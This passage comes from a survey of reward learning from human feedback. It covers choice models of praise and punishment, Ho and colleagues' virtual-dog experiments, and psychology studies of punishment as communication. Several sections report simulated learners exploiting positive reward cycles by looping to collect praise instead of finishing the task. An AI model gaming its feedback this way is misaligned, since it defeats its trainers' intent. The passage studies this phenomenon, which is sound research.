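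In the last row, her expectation depends on her goal. If the rug matters, she expected the detour, so the robot did worse than that. If only speed matters, she expected what the robot did, and the model makes praise and punishment equally likely. Punishment is therefore more likely under "only speed matters" than it was in the first row, so the robot's belief that the rug matters rises only to 0.64.

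Praise for the same crossing would lower the probability that the rug matters from 0.50 to 0.12 in the first case and to 0.19 in the last, but would not change it in the second.

These differences remain even if the owner is more reliable. As β grows without limit, every choice becomes a strict constraint, and a punishment means that the expected route was at least as good as the one the robot took. Larian and colleagues use this limit for their expert teachers. If the owner expected the detour, the robot would become certain that the rug matters. If she expected the best route, the probability would still rise only to 0.67, because even a perfectly reliable person may pick either of two equally good options. If she expected the five-step crossing, her punishment would rule out both candidates.

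A robot that doesn't know whether she expected the detour or the five-step crossing can treat them as equally likely and average the first two rows. The probability of punishment is then 0.19 if only speed matters and 0.57 if the rug matters too. After a punishment, the robot's belief that the rug matters rises to 0.75, and its belief that she had the detour in mind rises from 0.50 to 0.65.

### The same punishment under the other readings

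A robot that treats feedback as reward would record −1 for the crossing and look for something that scores higher. It wouldn't infer why the crossing scored badly, so it might well try a five-step crossing next.

The robot can draw a much stronger conclusion if the punishment is a verdict on whether its behaviour was correct. The four-step crossing is correct if only speed matters and incorrect if the rug matters too. As before, one scolding raises the probability that the rug matters to 95 per cent under the SABL model of Loftin and colleagues. The choice model gives only 64 per cent for an owner who expects the best route, although she seems to judge in much the same way. The figure is lower because she punishes correct behaviour half the time in the choice model but rarely in SABL. It would take five punishments in a row for the same crossing to bring the choice model to 94 per cent.

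If the punishment means that the crossing was worse than usual, the conclusion depends on the robot's habits. For a robot that usually takes the detour, the crossing is 2 better than usual if only speed matters and 2 worse if the rug matters too. Putting these numbers into the Boltzmann rule gives 88 per cent again. For a robot that always crosses in four steps, the crossing is exactly as good as usual under both goals, so the punishment is no evidence either way. COACH would make each step of the crossing less likely next time, without calculating any of this.

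### Two odd predictions

If the robot does exactly what the owner expected, the two rewards in the log-odds formula are equal, so the probability of praise is 50 per cent for any β. Even an owner who never makes a mistake would punish the robot half the time for meeting her expectations.

A robot therefore can't learn from her reaction if it takes the route it knows she expected. Suppose it knows she expects the detour and takes it. Praise and punishment are then equally likely whether or not the rug matters, so neither changes the robot's beliefs. Under SABL, by contrast, praise for the detour would be good evidence that the rug matters.

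Now suppose the owner always expects perfection. No route is worth more than the best one, so the log-odds of praise never exceed zero and she never praises any behaviour more often than she punishes it. If the rug matters and β is 1, she praises the four-step crossing 12 per cent of the time, a seven-step detour 27 per cent and the perfect six-step detour 50 per cent.

People don't seem to behave like this. The people on Mechanical Turk who trained a virtual dog to chase rats rarely gave the wrong feedback. If they had expected the dog to act correctly every time, then under the choice model they would have punished about half of its correct actions. Most of Sophie's trainers praised it more than they punished it, even while it was still doing badly. They meant some of that praise as guidance, but the model can explain the rest only if they expected Sophie to do even worse.

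An engineer could repair the formula by adding a constant g for generosity:

ln [P(+1) / P(−1)] = β · [r(ξ_R) − r(ξ_E)] + g

With g = 2, when the robot's behaviour meets the owner's expectations, she praises it 88 per cent of the time. But leaving g out and lowering the reward of the expected route by g/β has the same effect. The robot therefore can't tell from this feedback whether she expects perfection and is generous with praise, or expects less and is strict.

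Part of the problem is that the choice set doesn't include silence. A real owner who gets what she expected may not react at all. An engineer could add silence as a third option, but would then have to decide which trajectory it stands for.

### How the choice of standard connects the four views

The log-odds formula compares the robot's behaviour with a standard, and the expected trajectory is only one possible standard. Replacing it with something else produces models close to the other three readings of feedback:

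| What punishment stands for | What praise then indicates |
|---|---|
| A fixed score | The behaviour was good in absolute terms |
| Something always the same distance from the robot's action | The action was correct |
| The robot's average action in that situation | The action was better than usual |
| The best available action | The action was close to the best |

With a fixed score b, the probability of praise is

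P(+1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(ξ_R) − b]))

This is an absolute rating, because the robot's chance of praise depends on what it did and not on what else it might have done. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard statistical model of ratings that has this form when there are two possible ratings and β is 1. Longer scales have more thresholds. With the ratings "bad", "alright" and "good" and thresholds at −7 and −5, the owner calls the four-step crossing "bad" 5 per cent of the time if only speed matters and 73 per cent of the time if the rug matters too. A rating of "bad" would raise the robot's belief that the rug matters from 50 to 94 per cent, while "alright" would leave it unchanged.

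The threshold greatly affects how much the robot learns. If she can only praise or punish and the threshold is −6, a punishment for the crossing raises the probability that the rug matters to 88 per cent, as it did when she expected the detour. With a threshold of 0, she punishes the crossing 98 per cent of the time if only speed matters and almost always if the rug matters too, so the robot learns almost nothing.

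*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) analyses a related problem with yes-or-no feedback on parts of a trajectory. Its upper bound on the reward the learner loses grows exponentially with the length of the parts. This is because the total reward of a long part can lie far from the threshold between yes and no, where the answer is nearly certain and changes little with the reward. Dividing the trajectory into more parts therefore lowers the bound when learning the reward is the main difficulty.

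The choice model comes closest to treating feedback as reward when the owner gives absolute ratings. The two approaches still differ, because in the choice model a higher reward only makes praise more likely. But if the owner judged each complete route once against a fixed score, the route with the highest average feedback would also have the highest reward, and a robot that maximised praise would find it. If her standard shifted with her expectations instead, such a robot could earn more praise by behaving badly for a while and then improving.

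Ratings don't automatically fit the framework. In Metz, Geiszl and colleagues' *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), the choice set pairs the robot's trajectory with every possible rating, so all the options stand for the same trajectory. The Boltzmann rule would then give each rating from 1 to 10 a probability of 10 per cent, whatever the person wanted. Metz and colleagues avoid this by adding a separate requirement that the trajectory's reward should equal its rating. All the information about the person's goal therefore comes from that requirement rather than from the choice.

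For verdicts, suppose that an action is either better than the standard by d or worse than it by d. The probability that the owner labels it correctly is then

C = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

This is the trainer's consistency in Advise. Each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is the better kind by C / (1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same number. If the odds start even, this gives the formula Griffith and colleagues use to combine labels. A consistency of 0.8 corresponds to βd = ln 4, or about 1.4.

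Advise therefore matches a choice model in which every mistake is equally serious. If the differences vary, the owner's reliability varies too. With β = 1, she mislabels an action 27 per cent of the time when it differs from the standard by 1, but less than 2 per cent of the time when it differs by 4. A constant C, like the constant error rate in SABL, leaves out how much each action matters.

The advantage model requires a change in what the options stand for. Jeon and colleagues mention that an option can stand for a single action instead of a whole trajectory, with the action value Q in place of the reward. Suppose that praise stands for the action the robot took, and punishment for an action drawn at random from its current policy. The average value of such an action is V(s), so

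ln [P(+1) / P(−1)] = β · [Q(s, a) − V(s)] = β · A(s, a)

Jeon and colleagues use values that assume perfect behaviour after the current step, while the advantage in COACH uses the robot's current policy throughout. The two agree if the robot already behaves perfectly everywhere else.

This version makes the 50 per cent prediction less strange. In the small room, the advantage of stepping onto the short detour falls from 2.29 when the robot never takes it to 0 when it always does. If the owner can only answer +1 or −1 and β is 1, her average answer falls from 0.82 to 0 over the same range, and is 0.52 when the robot takes the detour half the time. So her feedback fades on average, as it does in the advantage model. But an owner who can vary the strength of her praise would give weaker and weaker praise, whereas in the choice model she ends up giving full praise and full punishment equally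 often.

If punishment stands for the best available action, the log-odds of praise become −β times the regret. Praise is then never more likely than punishment, as with the owner who expected perfection. Ratings with more than two levels avoid this problem, because an action with a small regret can still get a high score. Metz and colleagues tried simulating ratings from the gap between a learner's performance and an expert's, because they considered this closer to how people rate. For their main experiments, they simulated ratings from total reward instead.

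The results of the dog experiment fitted a standard somewhere between the learner's usual behaviour and the best possible. The choice model can represent such a standard as a mixture, because an option may stand for several trajectories. Suppose punishment stands for the best route with probability 0.2 and the robot's usual route with probability 0.8. In the small room, with β = 1, the owner then praises the long way round 61 per cent of the time if the robot usually crosses the rug, and 43 per cent if it usually takes the long way.

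## What people mean when they reward and punish

The four views rest on different assumptions about trainers, and psychologists have tested some of these assumptions. They have mostly asked whether trainers mean to reinforce behaviour or to communicate. An owner who gives her dog a biscuit for doing a trick may expect it to repeat the trick to get more biscuits, or she may expect it to understand the biscuit as a sign that it did the right thing.

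If the dog only has to do one thing, such as press a lever, a trainer who means to reinforce and one who means to communicate will give the same reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, separated the two intentions with a task in which the dog can retrace its steps. A trainer who praises each correct step may then create a positive reward cycle, a loop that earns the dog more praise each time, and a dog that maximises praise will repeat the loop instead of finishing the task. A trainer who means to reinforce should avoid such cycles, or remove them once the dog exploits them, but one who means to communicate can ignore them, because a dog that takes praise to mean "correct" gains nothing by collecting it twice.

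In this task, a virtual dog moves on a grid of three by three tiles, from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, so the correct route takes four steps. The other four tiles are a garden, which the dog should stay out of. However, the dog could also take three steps along the path, turn down through two garden tiles and step back onto the path where it started. If a trainer gives +1 for each correct step and for leaving the garden, and −1 for each step onto a garden tile, one lap earns

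1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2

With a discount rate of 0.9, endless laps have a return of about 4.1, while walking straight to the house has a return of 3.4.

### Feedback on single steps

Four years later, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported a series of experiments with this grid. In Experiment 1a, 39 people on Mechanical Turk each watched 24 single steps, covering every possible move from every tile. A different dog took each step, so participants couldn't react to a dog's past behaviour. They responded with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

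Each participant's responses to the six steps of the loop added up to +1.20 on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.61. The researchers also calculated that, for 38 of the 39 participants, a reward-maximiser with a discount rate of 0.99 would have ended up in a loop if given that person's feedback.

In these sums, two praises make up for one shock, but participants may not have believed that they do. So the researchers also asked them which packages of feedback a dog would prefer to no feedback. Thirty-five of the 39 participants thought a dog would accept two scoldings followed by four praises, but only 16 thought it would accept one shock followed by one treat. The researchers then counted a loop through the garden as a positive cycle only if the participant's own answers implied that a dog would prefer the loop's feedback to none. They counted going back and forth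 between two path tiles only if the participant responded positively to both steps. By this stricter count, 36 of the 39 still produced at least one positive cycle.

Shocks and biscuits are typical reinforcers, while scolding and praise are typical messages, so people might have used the physical and verbal parts of the slider for different purposes. Experiment 1b tested this with 80 new participants. Half could give only physical feedback (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit), and half could give only verbal feedback (two strengths of scolding and two of praise). With physical feedback, 36 of 40 people produced a positive cycle, as did 35 of 40 with verbal feedback.

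This is strong evidence against the first view, at least for a learner that looks far ahead. It also counts against a strict version of the third. If people measured each step against the habits of one untrained dog, their feedback would be the advantage, and advantages can't add up to a positive total around a loop unless the task rewards going in circles. Positive cycles fit better with people giving a verdict on each step or rating it against a fixed standard.

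The experiment doesn't rule out that participants were using reinforcement on an animal they believed was short-sighted. Ho and colleagues note that the two hypotheses make different predictions only if the learner cares about future feedback. Participants thought a dog would accept two scoldings for four praises, but they may not have thought it could plan a six-step lap to get the praise. Someone who believed that dogs only think about the next reward could reward every correct step purely as reinforcement. TAMER, which always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, would learn well from such a person.

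### Sixteen people who praised the path

Ho and colleagues also grouped participants by how similar their feedback was across all the steps. One group of 15 did what the communication hypothesis predicts, praising correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another group of 16 praised the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. The other eight fell into several small groups. The 2015 analysis used a different measure of similarity and found two groups of 17, so the exact sizes depend on the measure. That analysis found only one participant whose feedback looked suitable for a reward-maximiser.

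Neither hypothesis predicted the group that praised the path. A reward-maximiser could collect praise from them by walking back and forth. A learner that treated praise as a verdict would conclude that forward and backward steps were both correct, and would have no reason to prefer the house. Most of these people had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned reaching the house when they described it in their own words.

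The researchers suggest that these trainers wanted to teach "stay on the path" before the rest of the task, or assumed that the dog could already tell path tiles from garden tiles. In either case, their praise meant something like "you are allowed to be there". That meaning fits the second view poorly and is closer to an absolute rating of where the dog ended up, which the choice model can represent with a fixed score. An engineer who assumed that every trainer gives verdicts would have misread about two-fifths of this sample.

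### A dog that improves

In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained a single dog for eight short "game days". They believed it was learning from them, but the researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance. It moved at random on the first two days, then improved, and took the correct route on days six and seven. On the eighth day it walked the six-step loop. Experiment 2b was a longer version with 41 people, in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop.

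| Experiment | Perfect days before the loop | Average total feedback for the loop | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | None (separate dogs) | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 |
| 2a | 2 | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 |
| 2b | 7 | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

In Experiment 2a, 24 of the 37 participants still gave the loop a positive total. By the end of Experiment 2b, the average was no longer clearly above zero.

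Ho and colleagues still count both experiments as evidence for communication. People kept praising correct steps after the dog had learned them, though they could easily have removed the cycle by praising less or punishing more. Other loops, which the experiment didn't test, may still have had a positive total. But the researchers had said that if cycles disappeared once the dog had learned the task, this would weaken the evidence from Experiment 1, and the one they tested nearly had. A trainer who used generous praise as an incentive at first and then gradually withdrew it would produce a similar pattern.

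The decline in praise supports the third view, although praise fell much more slowly than the advantage, which is zero once the dog always takes the correct step. People still gave about 0.65 for a correct step after two perfect days, and about 0.43 after seven. If praise were a fixed verdict, it would not have declined. People may combine the two, using praise to mean "correct" but giving less of it when it no longer adds information. They may also have become bored.

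The third view requires trainers to know how the learner usually behaves, and they seem able to estimate this. After each day, participants in Experiment 2a rated the dog's ability, and their ratings correlated strongly with how often it was programmed to choose the best action (0.95 on average). Their ratings of its improvement since the day before were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.44.

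### Learners that exploit praise

In Experiment 3, the learners actually adapted to feedback. Ho and colleagues assigned 180 people to six learning algorithms, 30 to each. Four of the algorithms maximised reward. Two of these learned by trial and error which actions led to reward, while the other two had a map and planned ahead. One of each pair started with high reward estimates for actions it hadn't tried.

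The remaining two algorithms treated feedback as evidence about the target policy and used Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each policy. One started with all 2,592 possible policies equally likely. The other was limited to policies that would be best if each tile were worth +1, 0 or −1.

The researchers first used simulated trainers to check that the task could be taught in the ten days available. One simulated trainer gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished steps into the garden or back along the path. All six algorithms learned from this trainer. Another praised every correct step, and mainly the two interpreting algorithms learned from it.

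The human trainers got results like those of the second simulated trainer. All six learners came to stay on the path, but only the two that interpreted feedback went into the house reliably. The others collected praise on the path. The planners, which were better at finding rewarding loops, were harder to train than the trial-and-error learners.

In the first version, the learner took a random action a fifth of the time, which may have made its intentions hard to read. Experiment 3b removed the random actions, and the result was the same. Experiment 3c replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy with muddy feet, who had to walk to the bathroom on the wooden floor instead of the white carpet. Trainers could only scold or praise him, and they again did better with the learners that interpreted feedback. Experiments 3b and 3c each had another 180 participants.

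Ho and colleagues found no sign that trainers adapted when a learner exploited them. People praised correct steps as much when the learner maximised reward as when it interpreted feedback, and in Experiment 3a they gave slightly more praise to learners that planned. Praise declined over time in the later experiments, but no faster for the learners that exploited it.

This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Knox and Stone's maze study, in which people training far-sighted learners punished more than they praised, because the two studies measured different things. A learner that keeps turning back makes more mistakes, so a trainer who never changes her standards will punish it more often. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing responses to the same correct steps. Their comparison would miss a trainer who adapted only by punishing backward steps more harshly. However, a trainer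 who did this enough would have broken the cycle, and the learner would have gone into the house.

The results favour the second view as a guide to building learners, but they are less conclusive about what trainers intend. Engineers who want to reinforce behaviour also create positive cycles by mistake, as with the simulated cyclist that rode in circles. A trainer could likewise mean her praise as an incentive, fail to notice the loop and then not know how to fix it. With ten days of at most ten steps each, participants had little time to work out what had gone wrong.

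Some people who would praise a single step along the path, even a backward one, presumably stop praising backward steps when they watch the same dog wander about. If two-fifths of trainers had kept praising backward steps as much as forward ones, many of the interpreting learners would have had trouble choosing the house, but the trainers succeeded with these learners.

### Why a learner should interpret praise

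*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that treating praise as communication makes learning easier. It compares two kinds of learner. One treats feedback as reward, like food or pain, and works out how to get the most reward. The other treats feedback as information about an action's *value*, meaning the future reward the action will lead to.

Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn his praise, she will probably stop when he leaves the room. If she takes the praise as evidence that sharing is worthwhile, his absence doesn't change what she has learned. She may later discover why, perhaps by making friends through it, or come to enjoy sharing for its own sake.

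A learner can also learn about actions that nobody has commented on. In another of the paper's examples, a toddler climbs onto a chair to reach the kitchen counter, where there is a shiny object. His mother knows the object is a knife and scolds him for climbing onto the chair. If he treats the scolding as information about where his plan leads, he can conclude that he shouldn't climb onto the counter or touch the object either. Simple association could also link the scolding with the counter, but just as easily with the fridge.

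The evidence that people learn this way is mostly indirect, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a study by Cooke and colleagues in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, these children still ate more of it than children who had only tasted it. This result is hard to explain if the children ate the vegetable only for the rewards, but it doesn't show what they thought the stickers meant.

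Feedback about value differs from a verdict because several actions can have high value at once. This might explain why the 16 people praised every step onto the path. Suppose reaching the house is worth 1, the discount rate is 0.9 and the dog is on the last tile before the house. Going forward has a value of 1. Going back one tile has a value of 0.9² = 0.81, because the dog can still turn round and reach the house two steps later. A trainer who reported values would praise both steps, but praise the forward one slightly more. TAMER could still learn the route from this small difference, but a learner that only counted verdicts would miss it.

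*Social is special* therefore gives a reason not to treat praise as reward, but it doesn't show which of the other views is right. It mentions several ways a teacher might signal value. She could praise only the best action, or praise each action according to how similar it is to the best one or how likely she would be to choose it herself.

### Punishment as a message

If punishment works by communicating a message, it shouldn't need to cause harm. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea in four experiments. People expected harmless punishments that carried a message to be as effective as harmful ones, and in some situations they preferred the harmless kind. They readily looked for the message in a punishment and expected punishment to teach more when its message was easier to work out.

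Mott and Solomon (2025) found a related result for two kinds of punishment, those aimed at an action and those aimed at the person who did it. When a recipient mistook one kind for the other, people predicted the recipient's future behaviour from the mistaken belief rather than from the actual punishment.

These results fit any view that treats feedback as evidence about a goal, and contradict the idea that punishment works only through the loss it imposes. But much of this evidence concerns what people *expect* punishment to do. In practice, disapproval may become less effective if it has no further consequences. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) tested this with a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Some could send each other numerical messages of disapproval, and others could pay to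 reduce each other's earnings. The game lasted 40 rounds, much longer than in most such studies, because the researchers suspected that players would learn to ignore disapproval that never reduced their earnings. Disapproval alone sustained cooperation less effectively than reducing earnings did.

People also punish for reasons other than teaching. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) found that people paid to punish unfair players even when the target would never find out. Such a punishment can't reinforce behavior or communicate anything to its target. But people punished more often and more heavily when the target would know, so communication seems to be one motive among several.

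*Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* supports the same conclusion. After a partner betrayed them, players punished less if they could tell the partner how they felt, but they still punished a good deal.

People also don't always think of punishment as a message when they predict its effects. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes games in which cooperation fell when a bystander could earn money by punishing other players. Most participants had treated punishment as an incentive, reasoning that payment would lead to more punishment and that punishment would lead to more cooperation. Players who stood to benefit from cooperation therefore tended to choose games with a paid punisher, which reduced their expected earnings by nearly 20 per cent.

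### What observers infer from a punishment

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built a mathematical model of how observers interpret a punishment. In this model, an authority chooses between harsh punishment, mild punishment and doing nothing. The observer assumes that the authority weighs up three consequences of each response:

U = (bias × effect on the target) + (concern for justice × proportionality) + (selfishness × benefit to the authority)

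This leaves out two scaling constants. Proportionality is highest when the severity of the response matches the wrongness of the act. The authority then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with U in place of the reward. The observer uses Bayes' theorem to jointly infer the wrongness of the act and the authority's three motives from the response.

A simplified example with the robot's owner shows why this matters. The robot doesn't know whether crossing the rug is wrong. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she is fair, in which case she scolds it for 90 per cent of wrong actions and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Otherwise she scolds it half the time whatever it does. She now scolds it for crossing the rug:

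| Initial probability that crossing is wrong | Updated probability that crossing is wrong | Updated probability that she is fair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 59% |
| 50% | 82% | 80% |
| 90% | 98% | 87% |

If the robot is almost sure that crossing is harmless, the scolding mainly makes it doubt the owner, but if it already thinks crossing is wrong, the same scolding makes her seem fairer.

People made similar inferences. Radkani and colleagues wrote stories about imaginary societies with made-up offences such as "daxing", so that participants had no existing opinions about them. In their first study, 358 people rated the wrongness of the act and the motives of the authority on seven-point scales, before and after learning how the authority had responded. When they knew the authority cared about justice but knew nothing about the act, punishment raised their ratings of the act's wrongness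 by 1.3 points more than inaction did. The effect was about half as large when the authority didn't particularly care about justice. Punishing a wrong act made an authority seem 2.2 points more just than doing nothing did, but punishing a harmless act made an authority seem about 1.5 points less just.

Using settings from the first study, the model also predicted how 896 further participants would react in new situations, where the authority was a friend or a rival of the target, or gained or lost by punishing. Its predictions correlated with people's changes of opinion at 0.87 for wrongness, 0.77 for justice and 0.90 for bias. The correlation for selfishness was lower, at 0.65, partly because people judged unfair authorities to be more selfish than the model predicted.

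In a final study, people read about four harsh punishments for daxing. One group began by believing that daxing was wrong, and another that it was harmless. By the end, the two groups were still 2 points apart on whether it was wrong, and they now also differed by 1.7 points on whether the authority was just. More feedback therefore doesn't always bring observers closer to understanding what the punisher meant.

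This study supports the fourth view in one important respect, since observers seem to interpret punishment as an approximately rational choice. It also includes silence, which Jeon and colleagues' model of reward and punishment leaves out. The authority could choose to do nothing, and people drew conclusions from that choice. They learned more about an act when a rival of the offender let it pass than when a friend did.

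In Jeon and colleagues' model, the option to punish stands for the trajectory that the trainer expected, whereas in Radkani and colleagues' model it is an act with its own consequences, which the authority may want for selfish reasons.

Observers may also take the trainer's expectations into account. Ho and colleagues describe Meyer's work on the "praise/criticism paradox". People who think a teacher doesn't know their ability take praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one, but the effect reverses if they think the teacher does know it. This makes sense if praise means "better than I expected", because a teacher who praises a pupil for an ordinary result must have expected little. The paradox supports the third and fourth views, in which feedback depends on a standard, over the view that feedback is a simple verdict.

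### From cartoon dogs to machines

Participants knew that the dogs and the child were virtual, but Ho and colleagues never presented a learner as a robot or an artificial intelligence. According to the 2015 paper, they chose dogs because people are familiar with them but unlikely to think they have sophisticated minds. Even so, a trainer may respond to a virtual dog or child as if it understood what praise is for, and may not respond to a machine that way.

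Other studies suggest that people don't treat machines very differently. Some of the people who trained Knox and Stone's simulated car also created positive reward cycles, and Loftin and colleagues found no significant difference in training strategy when the learner looked like a robot instead of a dog. The trainers in these studies weren't asked how much they thought the learner understood.

The choice of participants may matter more. Ho and colleagues recruited all their trainers on Mechanical Turk for short sessions with a single map. Loftin and colleagues found that volunteers, some from dog-training groups, favoured a different training strategy than people on Mechanical Turk did. Experienced trainers, who learn to taper their praise, might also spot a positive reward cycle sooner or avoid creating one.

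The map's design also limits how far the results apply to other tasks. Ho and colleagues designed it so that sensible verdicts would add up to a positive cycle, and they accept that people may mix reinforcement and communication in other tasks. They also point out that the two are hard to separate completely. People naturally use a treat to tell a dog "correct" because dogs like treats, and few would use an electric shock to say that.

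Participants also had to work out from the learner's behaviour how it was using their feedback, but an engineer could tell them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that instruction can change how people compare clips of behaviour, so it might also change how they praise. If the owner knew that her robot was adding up its praise, she might say "good" only when it reached the door.

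## Whether one model covers every kind of feedback

Praise is only one of nine kinds of feedback to which Jeon and colleagues apply their choice model. They claim that the model fits many kinds, including some that seem to have a more literal meaning, but not all of them. Six of the nine show the pattern:

| Feedback | What the person chooses from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two routes on a screen | The route itself |
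| Demonstration | Every route she could take | The route itself |
| Correction | Every push she could give the robot | The planned route, bent smoothly through the point she pushes it to |
| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving it alone | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Language | Every instruction she could give | All the routes that obey the instruction |
| Reward and punishment | +1 or −1 | The route the robot took, or the one she expected |

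The row for language explains why a robot that hears "avoid the rug" shouldn't just stand still. Standing still obeys the instruction, but if the owner had wanted that, she would probably have said "stay there".

Some kinds of feedback fit into one model only after a change to the original method. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed that a robot can learn from the state of a room, since a clean rug suggests people have been avoiding it. Their method adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have left the rug clean. Jeon and colleagues instead average the rewards of those pasts, and acknowledge that the calculations differ.

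The difference can be large. Suppose that yesterday the owner of the small room either took the detour, crossed the rug and left footprints, or stood still all day, which is worth 0. Today the robot finds a clean rug. With β = 1 and even odds at the start, the two methods give:

| Method | Probability of a clean rug if she minds | If she does not mind | Updated probability that she minds |
|---|---|---|---|
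| Adding probabilities | 0.91 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Averaging rewards | 0.21 | 0.005 | 98% |

Standing still all day is so unlikely that it hardly affects the sum of the probabilities, but including it halves the average reward of the pasts that leave a clean rug.

Reward and punishment needed a bigger change to fit the choice model. Jeon and colleagues cite Advise and SABL as the original methods, but both treat feedback as a judgment of whether an action was correct, and neither includes a trajectory that the trainer expected. The choice model is therefore a new theory of praise.

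### Combining signals and choosing questions

The common form lets a robot learn from several kinds of feedback at once. If the signals are independent of each other once the person's goal is fixed, their probabilities multiply:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding function and β. Suppose that in the larger room, where the crossing takes four steps and the detour six, the owner picks the detour on a screen. Later she punishes the robot for crossing when she had expected the detour. Each response is 7.4 times as likely if the rug matters as if only speed matters. Together they favour "the rug matters" by 55 to 1, which raises its probability from 50 to 98 per cent.

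Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that has to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a table and a person. The robot considers 1,371 ways of weighting these three aims. First, a designer writes a reward function that works in two training scenes. The robot treats it as evidence and keeps every weighting that would produce the same movements there. Some of these weightings would move the arm badly in two new scenes, but an improved movement and then one comparison rule those out. The researchers generated all the feedback from a reward function they had chosen, so the example shows that the calculation works but not that people would give such feedback.

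Real signals are often not independent. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) tried to estimate from users' behaviour whether they valued notifications on Twitter, treating a request to see fewer notifications as proof that the user didn't value the notification. When the model assumed that all behaviours were independent given whether the user valued the notification, most of the estimated probabilities came out negative. In a better model, a click lowered the probability that the user valued the notification from 50 to 32 per cent, because people often click on a notification before they complain about it. When Milli included the link between clicking and complaining, the probability after a click rose to 65 per cent.

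The common form also helps a robot decide what to ask. It can calculate how much it expects to learn from each question:

expected information = the average of log [P(c | r) / P(c)]

Here P(c) is the probability of an answer given the robot's current beliefs, and the average is over all the answers and goals it considers possible. In the larger room, asking the owner to compare the crossing with the detour would yield about 0.47 bits of information, where 1 bit would remove all the robot's uncertainty. Asking her to compare a four-step crossing with a five-step one would yield no information, because any penalty for the rug applies to both.

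Jeon and colleagues simulated a learner that could ask for ten demonstrations or comparisons. It had to learn how much a person liked or disliked three colours on grids of 25 by 25 squares. Demonstrations ruled out many possibilities at first but soon added little, while comparisons were slower but eventually more precise. A learner that could ask for both made smaller errors on new grids than one with demonstrations alone, and needed fewer questions than one with comparisons alone. Other researchers had already used demonstrations first and comparisons later to train programs for Atari games and robot movement.

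The simulated person never made a mistake, and a demonstration counted as one question even though showing a route takes longer than pointing to one. The learner's rule also slightly favoured demonstrations, because it scored them by their average result and comparisons by their worst result. That bias can't fully explain the faster early progress from demonstrations, which also appeared when the learner used only demonstrations.

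### Why did she press that button?

When a robot asks for a comparison, the owner has no say in what kind of feedback she gives. But if she sees it heading for the rug, she may push it, switch it off or shout. Jeon and colleagues call her choice among these kinds of feedback a *meta-choice*, and argue that it is evidence too. In their model, she first picks a kind of feedback by the Boltzmann rule, with a separate rationality coefficient β₀:

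P(kind i | r) ∝ exp(β₀ × the average reward of what she would do with kind i)

She then picks a particular response of that kind, and the robot multiplies the two probabilities.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the rug being cheap and being an heirloom. The owner can switch the robot off, or push it so that it crosses only a corner of the rug on its way to the door.

| What happens | Reward if the rug is cheap | Reward if it is an heirloom |
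|---|---|---|
| The robot carries on | −1 | −5 |
| She pushes it and it clips a corner | 1 | −3 |
| She switches it off | 0 | 0 |

She switches it off. If the robot compares this only with leaving it alone, the probability that the rug is an heirloom rises from 50 to 58 per cent. If it also takes into account that she could have pushed it, the probability rises to 85 per cent, because with a cheap rug a push would have been better. (Both coefficients are 1 here.)

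Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. On one map every correction led through lava, so switching off was usually best, and a learner that considered the meta-choice between the two became more certain that lava was bad. On another map a correction was better, and the learner inferred that reaching the goal was important because the person hadn't switched the robot off. In both cases it made smaller errors on new grids than a learner that considered only the feedback itself. Its advantage grew with β₀.

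This simulated person chose exactly as the learner assumed. The researchers also tested the learner with wrong values of β₀. If the person chose between kinds of feedback with at least moderate care, these errors had little effect on the learner's beliefs. But if she chose at random, a learner that assumed she chose carefully formed badly distorted beliefs and performed worse. In the rug example, an owner who just used the nearest control would give the robot no reason to go beyond 58 per cent. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose poorly between kinds of feedback.

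### What two options leave out

For reward and punishment, the model has only two options, so it can't represent several other things trainers do, most obviously staying silent. An engineer could add silence as a third option that stands for a mixture of the route the robot took and the one the owner expected. But the Boltzmann rule scores a mixture by its average reward, which is never higher than the reward of the better route. Silence would therefore never be the single most likely response, and its probability couldn't exceed 50 per cent. Yet the reward-focused trainers in Loftin and colleagues' studies stayed silent after at least half of the dog's mistakes.

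A larger choice set is therefore not enough. The owner may also find scolding unpleasant, or feel that it isn't worth the trouble, and a cost for each response can represent this:

score of a response = β × reward of what it stands for − cost of giving it

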